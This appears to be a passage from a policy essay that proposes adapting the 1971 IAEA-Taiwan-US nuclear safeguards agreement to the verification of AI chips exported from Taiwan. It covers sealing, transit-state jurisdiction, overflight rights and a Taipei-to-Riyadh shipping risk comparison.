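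Under the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), Taiwan and the United States jointly notify the agency of nuclear items that move between them, and the agency lists the items and applies safeguards. Taiwan gives inspectors, and any agency property they use, the protections in the IAEA's privileges agreement. The three parties signed in December 1971, shortly after Taiwan lost its UN seat. *IAEA*, from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, describes cooperation on inspections that continues today.

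The arrangement has also expanded. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection measures through an exchange of letters. According to the White House document, the United States treats certain supplies from other countries, including Australia, France and the Netherlands, as American for safeguards purposes. A chip agreement could use the same approach to put every AI chip made in Taiwan on one list, whoever designed it.

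Such an arrangement would settle most practical questions in Taiwan. Inspectors could enter factories, count the chips and seal the crates, and the law would protect their seals and instruments. The nuclear agreement also allows listed items to go to a third country only if acceptable safeguards will apply there. An equivalent rule for chips would let them leave only for monitored data centres.

The notice rules would need more work, because the nuclear agreement deals mainly with goods coming into Taiwan, and the agency normally receives notice up to two weeks after the goods arrive. Chips leave Taiwan, and inspectors have to seal them before departure. Taiwan's bargaining position is also stronger than it was in the nuclear case, when it depended on the United States for reactor fuel, because the rest of the world depends on it for chips.

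The arrangement offers little protection once the aircraft leaves. It would bind Taiwan, the United States and the verification body, but a transit state would be a third party with no duties under it. Officers in a state that does not recognise Taiwan might also disregard seals and certificates from Taiwanese customs. The verification body should therefore issue both in its own name.

Taiwan has belonged to the WTO since 2002 as a separate customs territory, so the WTO's freedom of transit rules cover its goods. But Taiwan is not a party to the Chicago Convention, and Article 5 of that convention grants the right of overflight to aircraft of "the other contracting States". A freighter leaving Taipei could therefore claim that right if it were registered in Japan or the United States, but not if it were registered in Taiwan.

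Under the draft AI treaty, China could veto an arrangement with Taiwan, whose ratification of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it called "illegal". The United States now makes its agreements with Taiwan through two nominally unofficial offices, and Beijing might more easily accept an arrangement made that way. If a plane carrying a crate from Taipei made an emergency landing in Shanghai, China might also treat the crate as domestic cargo, not goods in transit. To avoid that argument, the treaty should protect any container with a registered seal, wherever its journey began.

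### Two routes from Taipei to Riyadh

Suppose 30 servers are going from Taipei to a data centre in Riyadh, and that Saudi Arabia has joined the treaty, the United Arab Emirates has not, and Taiwan has a three-way arrangement. The servers could go on a non-stop cargo plane over Vietnam, Laos, Thailand, Myanmar, India and Oman, or they could cross the same six countries but change planes in Dubai.

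| Place | Non-stop | Through Dubai | Legal protection for the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Loading | Loading | Three-way arrangement |
| Six countries below the route | Overflight | Overflight | None from the treaty unless they have joined; officers can reach the cargo only if the aircraft lands |
| United Arab Emirates | Not entered | Unloading and reloading | WTO limits on delay, but no duty to keep the seal intact |
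| Saudi Arabia | Arrival | Arrival | Full treaty procedure |
| Total jurisdictions | 8 | 9 | |
| Jurisdictions with a planned landing or take-off | 2 | 3 | |

Both routes pass through almost the same number of jurisdictions, so that number is a poor measure of the risk. The second route is riskier because it puts the crate in a warehouse where officers can open it without breaking any promise.

If 200 such shipments a year went through Dubai and officers opened 2 percent of them, the verification body could expect four broken seals a year. If the same shipments flew non-stop and one flight in 1,000 diverted to a non-member state, it could expect 0.2 diversions a year, or one every five years. Even if officers opened every diverted shipment, the non-stop route would produce only a twentieth as many broken seals.

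However, if officers in Dubai opened only 0.1 percent of shipments, the expected number of seals broken there would also be 0.2 a year. Non-stop flights would then offer little protection against routine inspections. They would still protect against a sudden decision in Dubai to open every shipment, which could break all 200 seals in a year.
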